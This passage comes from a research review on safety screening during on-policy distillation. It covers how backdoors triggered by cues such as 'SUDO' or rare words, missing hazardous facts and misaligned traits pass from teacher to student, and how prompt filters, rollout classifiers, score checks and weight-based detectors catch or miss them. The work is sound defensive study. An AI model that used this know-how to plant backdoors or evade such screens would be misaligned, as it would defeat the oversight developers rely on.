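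In each case, the student had to connect a cue with an option it already had. The student-probability factor does little to prevent this, but it does much more to keep the student from learning facts it lacks. With reverse KL, Tang and Yang's Qwen3-4B student still got most questions about the missing tables wrong, although its teacher answered all of them correctly.

Luo and colleagues print two example answers to cued requests. In both, the student stops refusing but gives an invented acronym and no usable instructions. A filtered student with the same backdoor might likewise agree to a dangerous request without knowing how to carry it out.

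The screened runs are therefore strong evidence about dispositions but weak evidence about missing facts. A loss that includes forward KL might still teach a filtered student some of the missing facts while a backdoor removes its refusals. Neither paper used a filtered student or applied such a loss to student-written text.

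## Where a screen can sit and what it catches

A developer using on-policy distillation can inspect the prompts, the student's rollouts, the teacher's scores and the trained student. Most of the experiments described so far that used a screen applied it to the rollouts. Checks on the other three can catch some of what a rollout screen misses, but they also miss things.

### The prompts

A prompt filter can run before training starts. With 50,000 prompts and four rollouts per prompt, it needs 50,000 classifications, compared with 200,000 for a rollout screen. Prompts are also usually shorter than answers.

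If the filter removes every prompt about virology, the student will seldom write a prefix that leads to a hazardous virology fact, so the teacher will seldom score one. This should limit the transfer of missing facts under any loss, including forward KL, though nobody appears to have tested this on a filtered student.

The main drawback of removing all dangerous prompts is that safety training needs them. Luo and colleagues took their uncued prompts from a dataset about harmlessness, and their students learned to refuse harmful requests by training on them. Keeping the prompts and changing the teacher may be better. MiMo-V2.5's developers already send some prompts to a frozen earlier copy of the student. A developer could similarly send every prompt on a filtered subject to a teacher with the same filtering, so the unfiltered teacher never scores the student's answers to them.

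Prompt filters do little to stop traits and skills from passing to the student, because harmless prompts can transmit them. For example, misaligned teachers passed on some of their misalignment through mathematics problems.

A prompt filter is more likely to catch a backdoor if the cue stands out. Luo and colleagues put the word "SUDO" in capitals at the end of the prompt, where a reader might notice it. Fu and colleagues put rare but natural words in background sentences, such as one about an atlas lying open beside some notes. Each attack used a fixed cue, so at 2% exposure the same rare word would appear in about 192 of 9,600 prompts. A developer might find it by comparing word counts with those in ordinary text, but the paper does not test this.

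It does test ONION, an older defence that deletes words that make a sentence less natural. With ONION, attack success fell from 89.2% to 30.8%. The paper doesn't state whether ONION cleaned the training prompts, the test prompts or both.

### The student's rollouts

A rollout screen can read each answer together with its prompt. Suppose a run produces 200,000 rollouts, of which 0.2% are hazardous. The classifier finds 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. All these figures are illustrative:

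| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 400 | 199,600 | 200,000 |
| Removed | 380 | 1,996 | 2,376 |
| Kept | 20 | 197,604 | 197,624 |

The screen reduces the hazardous share from 0.2% to about 0.01%. Only 16% of what it removes is hazardous, because harmless rollouts are so much more common. It wrongly removes 1% of the harmless text, and these mistakes probably cluster in subjects close to the hazard. They would matter little if they were spread evenly, but if half of them fell among 4,000 biology rollouts, the student would lose about a quarter of its biology practice.

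Deployed classifiers now flag harmless text much less often than this. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's earlier system raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and compute costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes its successor, which refuses 0.05% of real traffic and has 3.5% of the earlier system's computing overhead. The screen in the example would remove about 760 harmless rollouts at the first rate or 100 at the second, instead of 1,996.

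In the newer system, a small probe monitors every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this uses 40 times less compute than its baseline, a classifier that reads whole exchanges. The system judges a response in the context of the conversation, which would also help with screening rollouts, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be dangerous after a particular question.

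A low refusal rate doesn't show how much hazardous text a classifier misses. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found no single strategy that made the protected model answer all eight target questions in even half the detail of an unprotected one. This is good evidence about deliberate attacks on a chatbot, but screening for distillation is a different task, because a student's rollouts may contain only fragments of hazardous information, which can still be useful for training. The automated judges discussed in the previous section missed between 1.6% and about 13% of harmful responses, so the 95% detection rate in the example is plausible but not guaranteed.

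### Why the detection rate doesn't measure what passes

The 95% figure describes hazardous text and doesn't measure how the teacher's scores on the remaining 197,624 rollouts affect the student. The classifier doesn't check any of the teacher's probabilities for those rollouts. At 1,000 tokens each, the rollouts contain about 198 million positions. Sampled-token scoring gives one teacher probability for each position, while full-vocabulary scoring with a Qwen3 model gives about 30 trillion in total.

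Even a perfect classifier would keep the filtered student's vague answer to a virology question, but under forward KL the student can learn the name of the missing technique from the scores on that answer. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would remove the last 20 hazardous rollouts and leave the scores on the other 197,604 rollouts unchanged.

How much this matters depends on the hazard and the loss. The next table shows whether each kind of transfer depends on text that a screen would remove. "Yes" means that removing the text should stop most of the transfer, and "no" means that the transfer can continue through text that the screen keeps. An entry is "measured" if an experiment screened on-policy rollouts and tested the student for that hazard. The other entries are inferred from the gradients or from experiments without a screen.

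| Hazard | Sampled token, reverse KL | Student's top k, reverse KL | Full vocabulary, reverse KL | Forward KL on student text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Mostly yes (inferred) | No, once the word is in the top k (inferred) | No, but transfer is slow (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Skill | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| General trait | No (measured) | No (inferred) | No (measured) | No (inferred) |
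| Conditional behaviour | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (measured) | No (inferred) |

A screen has the best chance of blocking facts the student lacks under sampled-token scoring, because an unlikely word gets a large upward push only when the student writes it. In the earlier four-token example, removing every rollout with the unlikely token removed about 93% of the average push on it. The other variants can push a word up even when the student writes something else. Full-vocabulary reverse KL still passed on only a small share of the invented facts, but those runs had no screen, so the student-probability factor was probably responsible.

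The entries for skills are inferred. Students can practise a skill on harmless problems, which leaves a screen with nothing to remove, but nobody has tested whether a filtered student then applies that skill to a hazardous subject.

Each measured entry is based on a single paper. For traits, misalignment passed to the student at almost the same rate with and without a judge screening the rollouts, and an animal preference passed despite a strict word list. For conditional behaviour, the backdoor still grew with exposure after Fu and colleagues removed the harmful rollouts. The backdoor probably also grows under sampled-token and top-k scoring, because the teacher can penalise a refusal that the screen kept.

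### Hazardous text that becomes more common

A screen can also serve as a monitor. A student that learns a hazard from the scores will often start to write it, so a rising count of hazardous rollouts is a warning even if the screen removes every one before the update. To see the rise, the developer has to record what the screen removed and when.

False flags can hide such a trend. For example, the hazardous share might rise steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% over the 200,000 rollouts, counted in ten blocks of 20,000. With a false-flag rate of 1%, the screen would remove about 219 rollouts from the first block and 256 from the last, a difference that could easily be chance. With a rate of 0.05%, it would remove about 29 and 67, a clear increase. A screen that rarely flags harmless text is therefore much better for monitoring, even if its detection rate is the same.

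Two experiments show such trends. In the animal-preference runs, the screen removed a growing share of the students' continuations during training. Li and colleagues tracked their planted list error in the 128 rollouts from each training step. The error reached 10% of the rollouts soonest under forward KL, and later in every run with full-vocabulary reverse KL. It also reached 10% in three of the eight runs with sampled-token scoring. Such counts can also reveal a temporary problem that a test of the finished model could miss. At a high learning rate, for example, the list error appeared and then receded.

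When a hazard depends on a cue, the total count of harmful rollouts can fall while the backdoor grows. One of Luo and colleagues' students trained on 1,000 ordinary prompts and ten with the cue. Between the start of training and epoch 12, its rate of harmful answers fell from 33.0% to 3.1% on test requests without the cue and rose from 32.5% to 44.7% on those with it. If the training prompts produced harmful answers at the same rates, the number of harmful rollouts per epoch would have fallen from about 333 to about 35, and only four or five of those 35 would have come from prompts with the cue.

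Checking for words that are unusually common in the prompts behind removed rollouts would help. In this example, nearly half of the prompts containing "SUDO" would have produced a harmful answer by epoch 12, compared with about 3% of the others. None of the backdoor papers discussed here tests this check, and it works only if the cue appears in enough prompts and the screen recognises the behaviour as hazardous.

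A trend in the counts can have a harmless cause, such as a change in the mix of prompts. Repeating a fixed set of prompts throughout training makes the counts easier to interpret, as does training a control student with a different teacher. OpenAI describes a similar approach to monitoring GPT-5.6 in deployment, where automated systems look across conversations for unsafe patterns that may not be clear at any single moment.

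### The teacher's scores

Checks on the scores can act on the training signal before it changes the student. The simplest check applies a list of hazardous words to the teacher's probabilities instead of the text. The developer can leave listed words out of the loss, as one animal-preference experiment did, or record how often the teacher gives them high probability. This works only for hazards the developer can name in advance, and a word split into several tokens is harder to block.

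Fu and colleagues propose difference gated distillation, a check for backdoors that doesn't require knowing the cue. A language model first replaces rare words in each prompt with synonyms. The student answers the original prompt, and the teacher scores the answer twice, once after the original prompt and once after the reworded one. At each position, the software compares the teacher's two sets of probabilities using the equally weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the student trains on the scores for the reworded prompt, which should no longer contain the cue.

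With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both teacher and student and 2% exposure, this reduced attack success from 89.2% to 15.0%. The result depends on the threshold, and stricter settings make the student less capable:

| Threshold | Attack success | Instruction following (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 73.1% | 61.7% |
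| 0.01 | 31.7% | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% |

The threshold of 0.0025 behind the 15.0% result is so strict that the method probably replaces many ordinary scores as well as the ones that carry the backdoor. For example, if "Sure" and "Sorry" are the only options, and the teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 with the cue and 0.02 without it, the divergence is about 0.48, nearly 200 times the threshold. But a harmless change from 0.50 to 0.58 gives 0.0032, which also exceeds it.

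The teacher must process each rollout a second time, which should take much less compute than generating it. The method's main weakness is that it assumes the cue consists of rare words. The researchers hid the backdoor in such words, and their defence looks for them and replaces them. A cue based on writing style or the subject of the conversation could survive the rewording. Facts and general traits should also pass the screen, because a teacher that has them will usually show them with both versions of the prompt.

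Clipping is simpler and needs no reworded prompts. Luo and colleagues used sampled-token scoring and limited each score to a range from −τ to τ, a method they call Lazy Defense. These are the rates of harmful answers to cued requests:

| Teacher and student | Exposure | Epoch | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 3B | 3% | 8 | 35.7% | 14.0% |
| 3B to 3B | 3% | 12 | 67.2% | 47.7% |
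| 3B to 3B | 5% | 12 | 70.3% | 69.5% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 3% | 16 | 20.5% | 0.8% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 5% | 16 | 80.4% | 20.2% |

The benefit of clipping was mostly temporary. In the 3B-to-3B runs, it shrank as training continued and had almost disappeared by epoch 12 at 5% exposure. The smaller student still had much lower rates when the runs ended, but its rate at 5% exposure had risen from 1.0% to 20.2% over the last four epochs. The students remained safe without the cue, so clipping did not undo the safety training.

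Clipping is unlikely to stop the slight preferences that seem to carry traits. If the teacher gives a common word a probability of 0.52 and the student gives it 0.50, the score is about 0.04, far below any limit a developer would likely set.

An alarm based on large disagreements between teacher and student would have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues found that the size of a disagreement only roughly predicts how much the student learns from it. Such an alarm could therefore flag many positions where the student learns little and miss the small, consistent disagreements that change its behaviour.

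### The trained student

Tests of the trained student can detect a hazard however it got there, because they don't depend on the text or the loss, but they don't prevent the transfer. If the student fails, the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint, repair the model or train it again. Testing several checkpoints during the run gives an earlier warning and, as the delayed backdoors showed, reduces the risk of missing a hazard that appears just after a test.

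Ordinary benchmarks aren't enough to show which students have picked up an error. Li and colleagues found that for every forward-KL checkpoint with the planted error, a reverse-KL checkpoint from the same setting did the task about as well or better and made the error far less often. Outputs sampled at the deployment temperature are a better test than greedy ones for errors that a model makes only some of the time.

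The most direct audit of a filtered student is to test its knowledge of the removed subject before and after distillation. Small gains are hard to detect this way. On a four-choice test of 1,000 questions, a student that guesses scores about 25%, and a change of less than about 4 points between two such tests could be chance. If the student learned 2% of the answers from distillation, its expected score would rise by only 1.5 points. Comparing the probability it gives the correct answers before and after training would be more sensitive. This can also reveal partial learning like that seen with the invented tables, where one wrong digit made the whole answer wrong.

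Skills need a different test, because a student may get better at using hazardous information without memorising any. The developer can put a relevant document in the prompt, as in the open-book test from *Deep Ignorance*, and measure whether distillation improved the student's answers. Repeating that study's tamper tests would also be useful, because they would show whether the student relearns the removed subject faster after distillation than before.

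Backdoor tests are reliable only if the developer knows the cue, since even Luo and colleagues' student models with a strong backdoor became safer when the cue was absent. Trying many unusual words might reveal a backdoor that responds to more than its exact cue, but finding nothing wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

### Looking for an unknown trait

The tests above require the developer to decide what to look for. Several newer methods examine the training data or the change in the model to try to find a trait that nobody specified.

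Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for a system prompt that would explain a training dataset. They first optimise numerical vectors, used in place of the system prompt, to make the dataset as likely as possible. They then ask the model to describe those vectors in words, and build the description sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that fit the data best.

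The method, called SALVE, was tested on number sequences from teachers told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 cases, while the best existing method did so in 7 and the seven others in none. SALVE could also name a trait in datasets that had not changed the student's behaviour, so a positive result doesn't prove that the student acquired the trait.

SALVE examines text written by the teacher, so it would suit the off-policy stage that begins many recipes. It can't screen rollouts in the same way, because the student writes them. Hu and colleagues point out that their search works with almost any training objective. A developer could therefore try to find a system prompt that makes the original student match the teacher's scores, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

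Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights. They fine-tune copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task, and record how the weights change. A trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes due to skills should vary between tasks. Their method, STIFLE, estimates the direction of the trait as

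trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ · mean weight change

where S measures how much the weight changes vary between datasets. Suppose the change in the trait's direction averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the change due to a skill averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the two vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ amounts to dividing each average by its variance. This gives 100 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait, although the skill caused a larger change.

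The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and read what the model writes. In tests with animal preferences on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this made the model mention the preferred animal in response to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on task performance.

The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also requires several training runs. Egan and colleagues designed it for teacher-written data and a teacher that shares the student's base model. A developer could run on-policy distillation on several sets of prompts and compare the weight changes, but whether this would work is unknown. The comparison would probably miss a backdoor whose cue appeared in only one set, because the weight change would not be consistent across runs.

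*Distill to Detect* (2026) describes another way to expose hidden biases, through further distillation. The method requires both the suspected model and the checkpoint it came from. A developer who runs on-policy distillation normally has both, since the checkpoint is the student before training. The experiments covered only harmless preferences for an animal or a brand name, so they provide no direct evidence that the method would find missing facts, new skills or a backdoor that removes refusals.

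A developer who finds a hazard may not be able to remove it easily. Fu and colleagues tried three repairs on a backdoored student whose attack success rate was 89.2%. Mixing its weights with those of a clean model reduced the rate to 40.8%, removing parts of the network that ordinary inputs seldom use reduced it to 50.8%, and further training on clean data reduced it to 55.0%. Without the cue, the repaired students gave harmful answers to between 23% and 32% of requests, up from 15.8% before the repairs.
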